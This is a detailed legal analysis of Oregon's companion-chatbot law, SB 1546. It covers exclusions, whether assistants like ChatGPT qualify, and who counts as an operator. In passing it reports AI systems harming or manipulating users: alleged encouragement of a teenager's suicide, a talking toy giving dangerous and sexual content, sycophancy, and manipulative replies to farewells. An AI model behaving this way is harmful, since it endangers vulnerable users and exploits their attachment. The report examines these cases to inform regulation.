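Only the video game exclusion mentions mental health. A psychiatric hospital's chatbot could discuss little besides mental health and still be excluded because it supports patient care in a facility. Troutman Pepper Locke's summary could therefore mislead readers by describing the exclusions as covering nonemotional topics unrelated to mental health.

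The university's tutor is a simpler case as long as it teaches. Calling it a "companion" doesn't change the legal result, because the exclusion depends on how the software operates. A tutor can remember that a student struggles with calculus, and ask whether she is nervous about Thursday's exam, and still operate solely for education. The case would be harder if the university added a feature to keep lonely first-year students from dropping out, and the tutor began asking whether they had made friends. The university could say that keeping students enrolled is an educational purpose, but a judge could fairly call this a second purpose. A program that chats every evening about a student's social life is also much closer to simulating a friendship than a tutor is.

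The retailer faces the least risk. A message asking whether a new jacket fits is unprompted, but it isn't about an emotional topic, so the portal lacks the second of the three behaviors. The portal also fits "customer service or support", especially since the amendment added "or support". If the follow-up is really a sales pitch, "customer service" is a doubtful fit. New York's law addresses that case expressly by excluding systems that strictly provide information about a business's products and services. An Oregon retailer would have to rely on "business operations", which probably covers ordinary marketing.

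The amendment also helped the firm's example of a financial planning chatbot that asks about a client's life goals. The introduced list had no item for financial services, so the chatbot's owner would have had to call it customer service or productivity. The human resources assistant that asks new hires how they are settling in can still rely on "business operations", which was there from the start. (Section 4 takes up how far "productivity" stretches for an assistant such as ChatGPT.)

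All these answers could change after a software update. The exclusion uses the present tense, so a court would look at how the software operated when the user talked to it. If a vendor adds evening check-ins about feelings to a tool that once only booked appointments, the hospital could lose the exclusion even though it didn't choose the change. It would then have to argue that the tool doesn't simulate a relationship.

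### Characters in video games

The law excludes "software incorporated into a video game" if the software lets players interact only with the game's features and does not "respond to input" on mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other topics unrelated to those features. The wording is the same in the introduced bill and the final act.

A video game blacksmith that sells swords and remembers the player's last visit meets both conditions for exclusion if it talks only about swords and the game. It wouldn't count as a companion anyway, because it asks no emotional questions.

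The second condition is harder to meet when a large language model writes the character's lines, because players can type anything. Suppose a player types "I want to kill myself" to the blacksmith. If the blacksmith replies, "I can only talk about the forge," the software has responded, in the ordinary sense of the word, to input on self-harm. It has also responded if it gives the number of the 988 crisis line, and that reply addresses self-harm.

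An earlier version of the bill strengthens this literal reading. The Oregon Legislature's text of 16 February required a companion to "continue to respond with referrals" if a user kept expressing suicidal thoughts. The drafters therefore called a referral a response in the same bill that contained the game exclusion. The House later rewrote the protocol, and the final act requires a companion to "provide" a referral, but nothing suggests that the House changed the verb because of video games.

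On the literal reading, a game would lose its exclusion by giving a suicidal player a crisis number but keep it by ignoring him. Legislators working with the head of a suicide hotline are unlikely to have wanted that. A court could avoid this result by reading "respond to input on topics" to mean having a conversation about them. A game could then refuse to discuss suicide and steer the player back to play without losing its exclusion. It could also make a brief referral, though that stretches the wording a little more. California's exclusion supports this distinction more clearly, because it depends on whether the bot can "discuss" mental health or maintain a dialogue on unrelated topics.

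The broader reading seems right for refusals, since the first condition already limits the software to the game and refusing keeps it within that limit. It is less certain for referrals because of the earlier draft. But even without the exclusion, a studio has duties only if its character meets the whole test. The blacksmith doesn't, so its studio would have no duties either way. Showing the crisis number is the sensible choice for a studio.

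The exclusion matters more for a dating game. Its characters may remember the player, ask about his feelings and talk with him about his life, and the relationship is a feature of the game. If a character discusses only the story, the studio has a good claim to the exclusion. If she asks about the player's real divorce, the conversation goes beyond the game's features and the exclusion no longer applies. The characters most likely to meet the test for a companion are therefore also the most likely to fail the conditions for the exclusion.

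A game about depression raises a different problem because mental health is part of its story. The phrase "or *other* topics unrelated to the features of the video game" suggests that the law lists the three named topics because they, too, are normally unrelated to the game. On that reading, a character could discuss the heroine's depression but not the player's. A stricter court could treat the three topics as always forbidden, which is how California's wording reads.

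SB 1546 doesn't define a video game, whereas California's law defines one by the equipment people play it on. Even without a definition in Oregon, adding points and levels to a romance app and calling it a game would do little to help its maker avoid the law. The app would still have to refuse to discuss anything outside the game, and few customers would pay for a romantic companion with that restriction.

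### Smart speakers and the missing condition

The device exclusion changed the most in meaning. The final act excludes a "stand-alone consumer electronic device" that "acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant", and also one that "functions as a speaker and voice command interface". The introduced bill excluded such a device only if it did not perform actions of the type listed in the definition of a companion. The -1 amendment deleted that condition, and no later version restored it.

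The original condition was badly drafted because it limited the exclusion to devices that performed none of the listed actions, and those devices weren't companions anyway. One of the actions was generating output that could affect a physical environment, so a speaker would have failed the condition by turning on a lamp. The committee may have deleted these words just to make the exclusion work.

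A second possible explanation is that an exclusion with no condition would suit Amazon and Google, which both sell smart speakers and belong to the lobby group TechNet. The written record doesn't favor either explanation, but it does show that the committee could have copied better wording from California's law, which already withheld its exclusion from devices that sustain a relationship or generate outputs likely to provoke emotional responses.

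California, Oregon and Washington all exclude voice assistants, as Gluck notes, but their conditions differ. In California and Washington, a device must be a speaker with a voice interface, act as a virtual assistant and avoid relationships. Oregon requires only one of the first two conditions and doesn't include the third.

Suppose a smart speaker runs on a large language model. It remembers that its owner's husband died, asks her each evening how she is coping, and talks with her about her marriage for as long as she likes. Assume its maker designed it to be a friend to people who live alone, so it meets the whole test. The device exclusion wouldn't apply in California or Washington. It seems to apply in Oregon, because the speaker is still a stand-alone device that functions as a speaker and voice command interface, so the maker would not need a suicide protocol there.

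A plaintiff who argued from the act's purpose, which was to protect people from this kind of attachment, would be asking the court to restore a condition that the committee had removed, which ORS 174.010 forbids. The rule that a particular provision prevails over a general one doesn't help her either, because the device exclusion is the particular provision. The word "solely" appears in the first exclusion but not in this one, so a speaker that works as a voice interface is apparently excluded even if it also acts as a friend to its user.

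A court would probably treat the speaker in her kitchen and its software as one product when someone uses them together. Her best argument against this is that the exclusion covers a "device", while the definition covers a "system". The speaker itself may not be a companion, but the software that talks through it runs mostly on the company's servers, and the exclusion doesn't mention software. The text gives this argument some support, since the first two exclusions both begin with the word "software". But smart speakers generally depend on software running elsewhere, so if the argument were accepted, the exclusion would cover almost nothing.

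This exclusion doesn't cover the same assistant as a phone app, because an app isn't a device. Its maker must show either that the app doesn't meet the test or that the first exclusion applies. The widow could therefore be protected when she talks to the assistant through the app on the bus but not through the device at home, even though it has the same memory of her husband in both places. A company would probably build one protocol for both versions, but the act doesn't require it to.

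The exclusion is less clear for an assistant built into a phone. A phone is a consumer electronic device, and one with a built-in assistant does act as a voice-activated virtual assistant, so its maker might claim the exclusion. But "stand-alone" suggests a product made to be a voice assistant, rather than a general computer that includes one. A company that only supplies an app for other companies' phones couldn't make the phone maker's argument.

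### Talking toys and wearable companions

The teddy bear that Mitch Prinstein described to legislators is the natural test case for these words. According to the log of the Oregon Legislature (2026), he was the first invited speaker at an informational meeting on 3 February, the day after the bill's introduction. Willamette Week quoted Reynolds as saying afterwards, "I think we're all pretty much horrified here." At that point the device exclusion would not have covered a bear that behaved like a companion, but an amendment printed at Reynolds's request eight days later deleted the condition that ruled such a bear out.

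McLean (2026), an independent researcher who spoke at the same meeting, told the committee in *Written Testimony* that OpenAI and the toy company Mattel had announced a partnership in June 2025, that a startup called Curio was selling conversational playmates for toddlers, and that AI toys for children as young as three were already a multibillion-dollar industry in China. The senators therefore knew that talking toys existed when they voted, so they probably did not mean to exempt all of them without anyone mentioning it.

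The exclusion for a "speaker and voice command interface" is better read as not covering a toy made for conversation, such as a talking teddy bear. The bear might fit the words taken separately, since it has a loudspeaker and a microphone and a child can tell it what to do, but people don't ordinarily call a teddy bear a speaker. "Functions as" points to what the product is for, and a bear that chats with a child functions as a toy. "Voice command" suggests orders such as "play some music", and an "assistant" carries out tasks.

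Two outside sources fit that reading, though neither proves it. The Canadian Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026), a March notice to members, says that laws like Oregon's "could apply to AI-powered products across all categories". It lists Oregon's duties and doesn't mention an exclusion for devices. California's legislature has since banned, until 2031, the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), signed on 10 September, keeps the state's exclusion for voice devices in the same section that defines a toy, so California's legislators evidently didn't think the exclusion protected every talking toy. But California's exclusion still has the condition about relationships, so its legislators had less reason to worry about it than Oregon's should have had.

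The test itself may be the bigger obstacle for a plaintiff. Kumma, a talking teddy bear, is an example. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) recounts how researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund found that the bear explained where to find knives and how to light a match, and drifted into sexually explicit conversation. Its safeguards held at first but failed as the exchange grew longer. The company withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit.

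This behavior is alarming in a children's toy, but Oregon's definition doesn't mention any of it. A toy bear that tells children about matches counts as a companion only if it meets the whole test. Some toys meet at least part of it. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reports that some can remember what children say. A toy company could stay outside the law by leaving out the emotional questions, as could the maker of a romance app.

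A toy's maker might also claim the exclusion for education. A bear that drills the alphabet operates solely for education. A bear that teaches four-year-olds to name their feelings arguably does too, even though it would repeatedly ask whether they are sad. The claim is reasonable if the bear asks as part of a short lesson. If it asks at bedtime and then keeps the child talking, the middle reading of "solely" suggests a second purpose. Washington's education exclusion would be much harder to claim for such a toy, because that exclusion requires a school or instructional setting and forbids open-ended companionship.

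A wearable companion is less likely to qualify for the device exclusion than a smart speaker. Suppose a pendant listens to its wearer all day and sends messages to her phone, such as one asking how she feels after an argument with her sister. The pendant needs the phone to work, so it isn't clearly "stand-alone". If its replies appear only as text, it doesn't function as a speaker. If it listens constantly and sends messages without being prompted, it's also doubtful that it counts as "voice-activated".

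Its maker could try to strengthen that claim by adding a speaker, a direct internet connection and a few spoken commands for timers and reminders. The pendant would then do some of what a virtual assistant does, and the exclusion doesn't require that to be its only or main function. A toy company could argue the same for a bear that can set an alarm. A judge could reasonably answer that a few added commands don't change what a product "acts as", but the judge would then have to decide how much of an assistant a device must be, and the legislature gave no measure for that. California's condition would have avoided this question, because a pendant that sustains a relationship with its wearer fails that condition regardless of its other functions.

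## Whether general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are companions

Most people reach a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through an app or a website, so the exclusion for stand-alone voice devices doesn't apply. Coverage depends on the test for a companion and on the exclusion for software that operates "solely" for a practical purpose. The ordinary version of such an assistant is probably not a companion, but the answer changes if the maker adds a character meant to be a girlfriend. The ordinary version can remember users and talk about their lives for as long as they like, but it is much harder to show that it asks unprompted questions about feelings or that anyone designed it to be a friend.

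### What supporters, companies and lawyers said

Anyone who followed the bill in the news could have assumed that it covered ChatGPT. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon looks to regulate AI chatbots* (2026), a republished story by Linares, said that "AI programs such as ChatGPT" would have to remind users more regularly that they weren't talking to a human. The story reported the 12 February committee vote, so the definition already had its final wording, but the story didn't explain how ChatGPT would meet it.

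Some supporters had encouraged this view. The Transparency Coalition, which worked on the bill with Reynolds, gave senators slides titled *Chatbot Companions* (2026). According to one slide, a companion chatbot can be a product marketed as a companion or the companion features of a general-purpose chatbot. In two others, the coalition asks how ChatGPT, "used as a math tutor", could coach a teenager toward suicide. Those slides draw on the Raine family's lawsuit, in which the family alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's "closest confidant" over a few months and thousands of chats.

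No other supporter said as directly that general-purpose chatbots could count as companions, but the timing weakens the slides as evidence. FastDemocracy lists testimony by the group's Jai Jaisimha under the 3 February meeting, when the bill still had the broad definition in the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546* as introduced. ChatGPT easily met that definition. Nine days later, the committee replaced it with one much harder to meet.

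A plaintiff could reply that supporters kept talking about chatbots in general after the change. Lines for Life's *Please Support SB 1546*, a flyer written after the Senate vote, presents the bill as the result of work with "major Artificial Intelligence (AI) operators represented by TechNet". Jefferson Public Radio names OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the companies in TechNet's network, so the flyer comes close to calling OpenAI an operator. In *Support for SB 1546 A*, Donley (2026) testified for the advocacy group Oregon Consumer Justice that AI chatbots already shape how people "learn, work, and connect".

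But supporters used the word "chatbot" loosely. According to the flyer, about 72% of American teenagers have used "AI chatbots". McLean gave senators the same percentage for "AI companions", citing a Common Sense Media survey, and explained that the term did not cover general-purpose tools used mainly for information or homework. Whoever wrote the flyer probably wasn't thinking about the difference between chatbots and companions.

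TechNet's position doesn't show whether general-purpose chatbots are companions either. Its regional director, Rose Feliciano, told Linares that she was working with a coalition of companies to get "clear definitions", but Linares didn't report whether she wanted the definitions to cover ChatGPT. TechNet may have become neutral because its members thought the final wording excluded their assistants, or because they expected to be covered and decided they could accept the duties.

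The legislators' remarks suggest different readings of the act. In the radio interview with Frost's byline, the host asked Reynolds whether regulation could keep a useful chatbot from becoming toxic. "Absolutely," she said, and later added, "Let's just stick with the math help." She evidently thought the act would reach a homework helper that users came to depend on emotionally. In the House sponsors' press release, Representative Cyrus Javadi said that AI "can answer questions" but shouldn't pretend to be a real friend, and that the bill was about companies that "want to build AI companions", which sounds more like a law about products made for companionship.

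Reynolds's floor letter of 18 February and Representative Dobson's of 3 March are better evidence of the legislature's intention than either remark, because both letters were written after the definition was final.

Nieubuurt's summary for the House committee may contain the most useful sentence for a plaintiff. It describes AI chatbots as "generally designed to communicate like a friend or confidant", which uses the act's own word, "designed", and makes no exception for general-purpose products. But the sentence is background on the technology, and the committee did not adopt the summary. If a court took the sentence literally, nearly every chatbot would meet the design requirement.

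Other writers separate how people use a product from what it is. A letter to colleagues from the California State Senate (2025), written while California's bill was pending, called Adam Raine's exchange with ChatGPT "similar to those seen with companion chatbots". This comparison suggests that the writer put ChatGPT in a different category. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that policymakers worry about both companion bots and all-purpose services that people often use "in companion-like ways". Oregon's test covers design as well as use, so such use doesn't by itself bring ChatGPT under the act.

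Lawyers and policy analysts have not agreed on whether general-purpose chatbots are companions. Baker Botts states that general-purpose assistants "fall outside scope" but gives no reason. The Future of Privacy Forum lists general-purpose chatbots among the products that California's and Washington's definitions could reach. It is more cautious about Oregon, where it expects that some chatbots with enough interaction or personalization may qualify. According to Gluck's chart, Oregon requires evidence of "relational dynamics". Baker Botts is probably right about ordinary assistants, but the answer depends on what the product does, which its maker can change with an update.

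### Memory, unprompted messages and personality settings

Memory is the easiest behavior to show. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations as well as facts it had saved, and Google and Anthropic gave Gemini and Claude memory across conversations the same year. These features exist to personalize replies, which is what the first behavior requires. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke thinks even a customer service bot that recognizes returning users arguably meets this requirement. If the test is how the maker designed the product, the fact that some users turn memory off is a weak defense.

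The third behavior, an ongoing dialog about personal matters, is also fairly easy to show for users who confide in an assistant. The Raine lawsuit describes conversations that moved from homework to hobbies, plans for medical school and then anxiety. An assistant that continues such a conversation whenever the user returns is arguably sustaining it. OpenAI could argue that the user sustains the dialog and the software only replies, but that reading seems too narrow because Replika also depends on a user who keeps writing back.

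The most doubtful part is whether general-purpose chatbots ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. They normally wait for the user to write, but two features that OpenAI introduced in 2025 go somewhat further. Scheduled tasks, introduced in January, let a user tell ChatGPT to send a reminder or carry out a request at a set time. Pulse, which OpenAI previewed in September for subscribers to its most expensive plan, looked through past chats and feedback overnight and prepared updates for the morning.

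A scheduled task is unlikely to count as the second behavior, because a user who tells ChatGPT to ask her every night how she is feeling has solicited the question. Pulse comes closer, because the software chooses the subject, but dinner ideas and news summaries aren't questions about emotional topics. An update that asked how she was coping with a breakup she had mentioned earlier would fit very well.

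Character.AI, an app for talking with characters, is a clearer case. After McLean closed her test conversations in 2025, the app sent her notifications such as "Can't sleep?", which didn't respond to anything she had written. A court might still debate whether sleeplessness is an emotional topic, but it would easily find that the question was "unprompted".

Most of the evidence that a general-purpose assistant is a companion would be follow-up questions it asks inside a conversation. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay about his grandfather, and the assistant helps and then asks whether the student misses him. That question might count as "unprompted" on the broad reading of the word but not on the narrow one, and ordinary assistants would often ask such questions. The choice of reading matters more for ChatGPT than for Replika, which also sends check-ins.

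Even the case that helped prompt the bill might not meet this requirement. The allegations on the Transparency Coalition's slides include that ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note and commented approvingly on Adam's plans, but none describes it raising an emotional subject with a question he hadn't prompted. A family bringing a similar case in 2027 would need to search the full chat logs for such questions.

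The design requirement is the other serious obstacle for a plaintiff, though personality settings provide some evidence that a product meets it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered several preset personalities, including one called "Listener". A warm manner alone doesn't simulate a relationship, since a bank clerk can be warm with customers, but a preset built to sound supportive in personal conversations is better evidence than a neutral default. Voice modes are weaker evidence because, although a natural voice makes a product more "human-like", which is one part of the test, people also use voice for practical tasks such as asking for recipes.

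The dispute over GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, probably best shows how both sides would argue about design. McLean told senators that OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and that some users grieved. MIT Technology Review had interviewed women who considered the older model a romantic partner. OpenAI restored access within days, although it had recently acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of "delusion or emotional dependency".

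A plaintiff would argue that a company that brings back a model after learning about these attachments has chosen to supply a relationship. OpenAI could answer that it brought back a product customers liked for many reasons, and that, according to McLean, its training of GPT-5 put more emphasis on reducing sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user says). OpenAI has the better argument on these facts, because knowing that some people fall in love with a product isn't the same as designing it to make them do so. That argument would be weaker if a company measured the attachment and then adjusted the model to increase it.

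### What research on emotional use can prove

INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite, measures companionship behavior in general-purpose models. It has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviors and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. The researchers tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four, though the models differed markedly.

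These results help a plaintiff argue that general models can sound like companions, but they don't show that a product has the three behaviors in Oregon's definition. Every reply in the benchmark follows a prompt, so the results can't show that a model raises emotional topics unprompted. The researchers also tested models, while Oregon's definition covers a "system", which for a consumer would include the app's memory and notifications. Companies have since replaced the tested models with newer ones.

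McLean described a four-week randomized experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with close to 1,000 adults. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less, and showed greater emotional dependence. These links were strongest among heavy users who had personal or emotionally supportive conversations. McLean took this as evidence that chatbots can intensify dependence. That may be right, but the findings are associations with time spent using ChatGPT, and lonelier people may simply have used it more.

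The experiment is mainly useful for the third behavior in Oregon's test, because it shows that ChatGPT can carry on personal conversations over several weeks. A survey by McBain and colleagues, which McLean also cited, suggests that such conversations are common among young people. It found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and nearly two-thirds of those did so at least monthly. But a teenager who asks for advice has started the conversation, so neither study provides much evidence about the second behavior.

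In another study cited in McLean's testimony, researchers tested 25 consumer chatbots in simulated adolescent health crises. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately about 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companions, and gave appropriate referrals in 73% of cases, compared with 11%. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could cite these results as a reason the legislature would have concentrated on companions. A plaintiff could fairly reply that a 73% rate leaves many teenagers without an appropriate referral, and that short simulated crises don't reproduce months of conversation like Adam Raine's.

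A count of the questions an assistant asks would help more than any of these results. The research on companion apps that McLean described offers a method. Researchers examined more than 1,200 real farewells on apps including Replika and Chai, and found that 37% triggered a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt. A similar sample of ChatGPT conversations could show how often the assistant raises an emotional topic first, how often it asks a follow-up, and whether memory or a personality setting changes the rate. This would not settle the design question, but a high rate under the default settings would make it hard for the maker to call the questions accidental.

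### Whether "productivity" excludes an all-purpose assistant

If a general-purpose assistant met the test, its maker would probably turn to "productivity" or "information analysis" in the list of excluded purposes. The word "solely" makes this a poor defense for the consumer version of ChatGPT, because a general-purpose product has, almost by definition, no sole purpose. People use it to write code, but also to choose a baby's name or talk through a quarrel with a sister. If "productivity" were read broadly enough to cover all of these uses, Replika could claim the exclusion too, because a user who feels less lonely may work better. "Information analysis" has the same problem, since every language model analyzes the text that a user types, including messages about a breakup.

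The exclusion is much more useful for a narrower product built on the same model. A coding assistant that a company provides for its programmers operates for productivity. That purpose doesn't change if a programmer tells it his marriage is ending and it replies kindly. The maker's position would be worse if the assistant remembered the marriage and asked about it the next morning, and worse still if the maker advertised the product as someone to talk to.

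An office tool shouldn't lose the exclusion because one user befriends it, but a maker that invites personal conversation can't claim the exclusion just because most people use its product for work. The act sets no percentage of work use that would qualify. A product used 95% for coding and 5% for friendship doesn't operate "solely" for productivity if its maker built it for both.

However, an assistant that doesn't qualify for the exclusion isn't necessarily a companion. The maker of an ordinary assistant can better defend itself by arguing that the assistant doesn't ask emotional questions than by claiming that everything its users do is productive.

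### One companion character inside a larger product

An all-purpose chatbot can contain something much closer to a companion. McLean told senators that in 2025 the social network X launched a companion-style feature inside its assistant, Grok. The feature's characters included Ani, a girlfriend drawn in anime style, and a cartoon red panda called Good Rudi, who also had a murderous second persona.

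The maker would find it very hard to argue that Ani wasn't designed to simulate a romantic relationship. It could still contest the behaviors. Good Rudi, for instance, opened a conversation with McLean by saying "Magic calls, little listener," which is a greeting rather than a question about an emotional topic. But it would be unusual for a girlfriend character never to ask how the user feels, so the plaintiff would probably find evidence that Ani does.

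If Ani meets the whole test, the better view is that only Ani is a companion and the surrounding Grok app is a companion platform. Oregon's enrolled act defines a platform broadly, as any site, app or mix of hardware and software on which a companion can run and people can interact with it. On the broadest view, Ani would make all of Grok a companion, including the mode that answers tax questions, but then the act would have little need for a separate definition of a platform.

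Some duties cover the platform as well as the companion, so a single companion character can affect an operator's duties to users who never open it. An operator must have the suicide protocol for a companion platform as well as for a companion, and the protocol must detect suicidal "input from the user". Those words don't limit the input to messages sent to the companion, so a user who tells the tax mode that he wants to die has arguably given the platform such input. But the act requires "an artificial intelligence companion" to provide the crisis referral, and on the better view the tax mode isn't one.

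The text supports an awkward reading in which the operator must detect suicidal messages and prevent encouragement across the platform, but must give a referral only in conversations with the companion, Ani. A court could make these provisions consistent by limiting the whole protocol to those conversations, or by requiring a referral everywhere in the app. No sensible company would build its software to give referrals only through Ani, because once it had detected a suicidal message in any mode, giving the 988 number would take almost no extra work.

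The rules for minors also differ in what they cover. The duty to prevent simulated romantic interest applies only to the companion, while the duty to prevent sexually explicit images covers the "companion or artificial intelligence companion platform". Adding a companion such as Ani to an app could therefore bring the app's separate image generator under the image rule.

This gives companies a reason to put companion characters in a separate app. Giving the character its own button wouldn't be enough, because the app would still let people use the character. A company might also try to divide the three behaviors among features, with memory in the account, check-ins in a notification service and long personal talks in voice mode. That should fail if the user experiences the features as one conversational partner, because the definition covers a "system", which can have several parts.

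Characters that users create are harder to classify. The act requires a system to be "designed to simulate" a relationship but doesn't specify who must have designed it. Suppose a man types "Act as my girlfriend" into a general-purpose assistant, and it plays the role for an evening. It would be a stretch to call his one sentence the design of a system. If the assistant remembers the role and resumes it every night for a year, the relationship looks sustained, but he still supplied most of the design.

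A published character is a stronger case. ChatGPT has let users build and share custom versions since 2023. If someone publishes a devoted boyfriend character with stored instructions and a backstory, later users meet a finished character designed for that role. The company could say that it supplied only a general tool, but the definition, as worded, doesn't require the company to have designed the character. If the character had all three behaviors, the app that hosts it would be a companion platform, even if the company didn't know the character existed.

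That result may seem harsh, since one hobbyist could change the legal position of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The second behavior makes it less likely, because a published character that only replies to messages would probably not be a companion if "unprompted" has its narrower meaning. The company faces a greater risk if its own notification service lets any character message users first, since the company would then supply the one behavior that most user-made characters lack.

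## Who counts as an operator

Only an operator has duties under SB 1546. Several people or companies may be behind a companion, and the law may not cover all of them. The bill's final text defines an operator as a person that "controls or makes" a companion or a companion platform "available to users in this state".

Summaries tend to simplify this wording. Baker Botts puts "controls or makes available" in quotation marks, but in the act the words for the companion and its platform come between "makes" and "available". The shortened version obscures an ambiguity in the act. "Available" clearly goes with "makes", but it's uncertain whether "available to users in this state" also limits "controls".

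### How to read "controls or makes"

On the widest reading, controlling a companion is enough to make a company an operator, wherever its users are. A company in Boise that offers a companion only to people in Idaho would then be an operator under the Oregon law. It wouldn't need the suicide protocol, which concerns access by "users in this state", but it would have to post a yearly report, because that duty has no such limit.

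On a narrower reading, "available to users in this state" describes the companion. A person is then an operator if it controls a companion that people in Oregon can use, even if someone else supplies the companion to them. The Boise company is not an operator on this reading, but a software vendor is an operator if its customer offers the vendor's companion in Oregon.

Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) suggests a third reading by describing both states' laws as covering anyone who makes a companion available or "controls access to" it. That wording comes from Washington's law. If it applied in Oregon, a vendor that fully determined how a companion behaves, but left accounts and passwords to its customer, could argue that it controlled the product but not access to it.

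The second reading is the best of the three. Morgan Lewis's reading requires a judge to insert the word "access", which ORS 174.010 forbids. The bill's history also counts against it. The introduced bill covered a person that "operates or makes" a companion or platform available, and nobody would have taken "operates" to mean "operates access to". "Controls" later replaced "operates". The widest reading is grammatically sound, but judges usually assume that a legislature is regulating its own state, and the second reading fits that assumption without adding a word.

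"Users in this state" doesn't require the operator to be in Oregon. A website that anyone can open is available in Oregon even if its owner has never thought about the state. An owner could try to avoid the law by refusing Oregon sign-ups, and one Oregon user who disguises her location probably wouldn't make the owner an operator. The phrase most naturally refers to where people are when they use the companion. It would therefore cover a tourist in Bend but not a Bend resident on vacation in Hawaii, though few companies would turn off a suicide protocol when a user leaves Oregon.

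### From "operates" to "controls"

The -1 amendment of 11 February replaced "operates" with "controls" in the definition of "operator". Hart's summary of the amendment doesn't discuss the change. The drafters may simply have wanted to avoid defining "operator" partly as a person that operates something.

The amendment's new verb, "controls", still matters because it moves the definition toward whoever makes the decisions. A contractor that keeps a companion running on another company's instructions arguably operates it without controlling it. The company giving the instructions controls it, even if none of its employees works on the software directly.

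The act doesn't define "control", which ordinarily means the power to direct something. For a companion, that would include writing its instructions, deciding what it remembers, scheduling its check-ins and switching it off. Two companies can share those powers. A parent company is a harder case because its power comes from owning the business that runs the companion. A plaintiff would have a much stronger claim against the parent with evidence that it made decisions about the product.

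The introduced bill put the duty to give notice on "a provider" of a companion or "an operator" of a platform that gave access to one. The drafters evidently thought one company might supply the companion and another the website. The amendment also dropped "provider" altogether and put the duty on "the operator".

The drafters probably thought "operator" already covered providers, because the definition still applies to someone who controls or supplies either the companion itself or the platform. A vendor could argue, however, that the legislature meant to leave providers out.

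### Whether a public university or hospital is a "person"

An operator must be a "person", which SB 1546 doesn't define. The general definition in the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 174.100* therefore applies unless the context requires otherwise. It "includes" individuals, corporations, associations, firms, partnerships, limited liability companies and joint stock companies. This list covers private businesses and hobbyists working alone, but it doesn't mention government.

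Baker Botts warns universities and healthcare systems about the law without distinguishing public institutions from private ones. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Public Body Glossary* (2024) counts public universities, community colleges and county health departments as public bodies. For a tutor or a bedside chatbot, the exclusions for education and patient care will usually matter before public status does. But if a county health department gives a companion app to older people who live alone, the patient care exclusion doesn't apply, because those users aren't in a facility. The county's status as a public body then becomes important.

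Other Oregon statutes suggest that the county is not a "person". *ORS 15.400* defines the word as a person under ORS 174.100 "and a public body". The extra words would be unnecessary if the general definition already covered public bodies. In the *2011 Oregon Revised Statutes*, the arbitration law expressly lists governments and their agencies, and a definition in the chapter on attorneys expressly lists public bodies. The legislature added no such language to SB 1546.

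A plaintiff would reply that "includes" normally introduces examples, so the list in ORS 174.100 may be incomplete. She could add that the list mentions corporations, and some public bodies are corporations. Under a section reprinted in the Oregon Legislature's *2019 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2019), a "special government body" can be a public corporation that a statute creates and designates as one. A public hospital or university set up that way is arguably one of the "corporations" on the list. But the arbitration law lists "corporation" and "public corporation" separately, which suggests that "corporation" alone may not cover public corporations.

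The county health department has the better argument that it is not a person, but a public corporation's position is much less certain. Even a public body that counts as a person could raise other defenses, such as the immunity for discretionary decisions in *ORS 30.265*. But a private vendor that built and still runs the county's app is a person, so the app's users would probably still have an operator to sue.

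### How far a "companion platform" extends

Anyone who controls or supplies a companion platform is an operator, even if they don't control or supply the companion itself. A platform is a website, application or other mix of software and hardware that "allows or facilitates" both operating a companion and interacting with it. This would include a messaging service that lets other companies add companions, or a site that hosts characters written by its users.

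"Facilitates" is broad, since a product can facilitate something merely by making it easier, and "allows" can be even broader. A phone is a combination of software and hardware that allows Replika to run and the phone's owner to talk with it. Read literally, the definition would require a phone maker to have a suicide protocol before anyone in Oregon could use the phone. A laptop with a web browser would raise the same problem.

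Other parts of the act support a narrower meaning. The notice that output is artificial must appear "on" the platform, and the rules for minors refer to users of "the operator's" companion or platform. Those provisions make sense for the app or site where people use the companion, but not for every device it runs on. The word "and" also narrows the meaning, because a product must help with both operation and interaction. An advertisement for a companion does neither, and a service that checks users' ages may help them reach the companion but doesn't help it run.

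Nieubuurt's summary for the House committee assigns the reporting duty to "platform operators", which suggests the analyst was thinking of companies that run chatbot sites and apps. The phrase can't narrow the definition, though, because the act also covers people who control or supply a companion without running a platform.

### One companion and five companies

Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that each of these laws could cover a "broad swath of operators". A hypothetical product shows who that might include in Oregon. A developer sells access to a general-purpose language model. A vendor uses the model to build a companion called Wren, adding memory, evening check-ins and instructions to behave as a close friend. A wellness business in Eugene licenses Wren and sells it under its own brand. Subscribers download it from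 an app store, and it runs on a cloud company's servers. In this example, Wren meets every part of the test for a companion and no exclusion applies.

The wellness business is plainly an operator, because it sells Wren to people in Oregon. The definition covers a business that controls a companion or makes one available, so this one qualifies even if it can't see or change how Wren works. That may well be its position, since Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that companies with licensed chatbots may have "limited visibility and control" over them. Baker Botts are right that the law can apply to a tool licensed from someone else. The answer might differ for a business that only recommended Wren in a newsletter, since recommending a product is not the same as supplying it.

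The vendor is probably an operator too, because it controls Wren's memory, check-ins and instructions, and the companion is available to users in Oregon. Its main objection would be that it deals only with businesses and never makes anything available to users. That objection would not work, because the definition covers controlling a companion as well as making one available.

The vendor can more easily argue that it doesn't control the product if it gives the wellness business a copy of the software to run and alter as it likes. It then resembles a manufacturer that has no further role after selling a machine. Many vendors keep much more control. A vendor that can release the kind of unapproved update Baker Botts warns about will struggle to deny that it controls the product.

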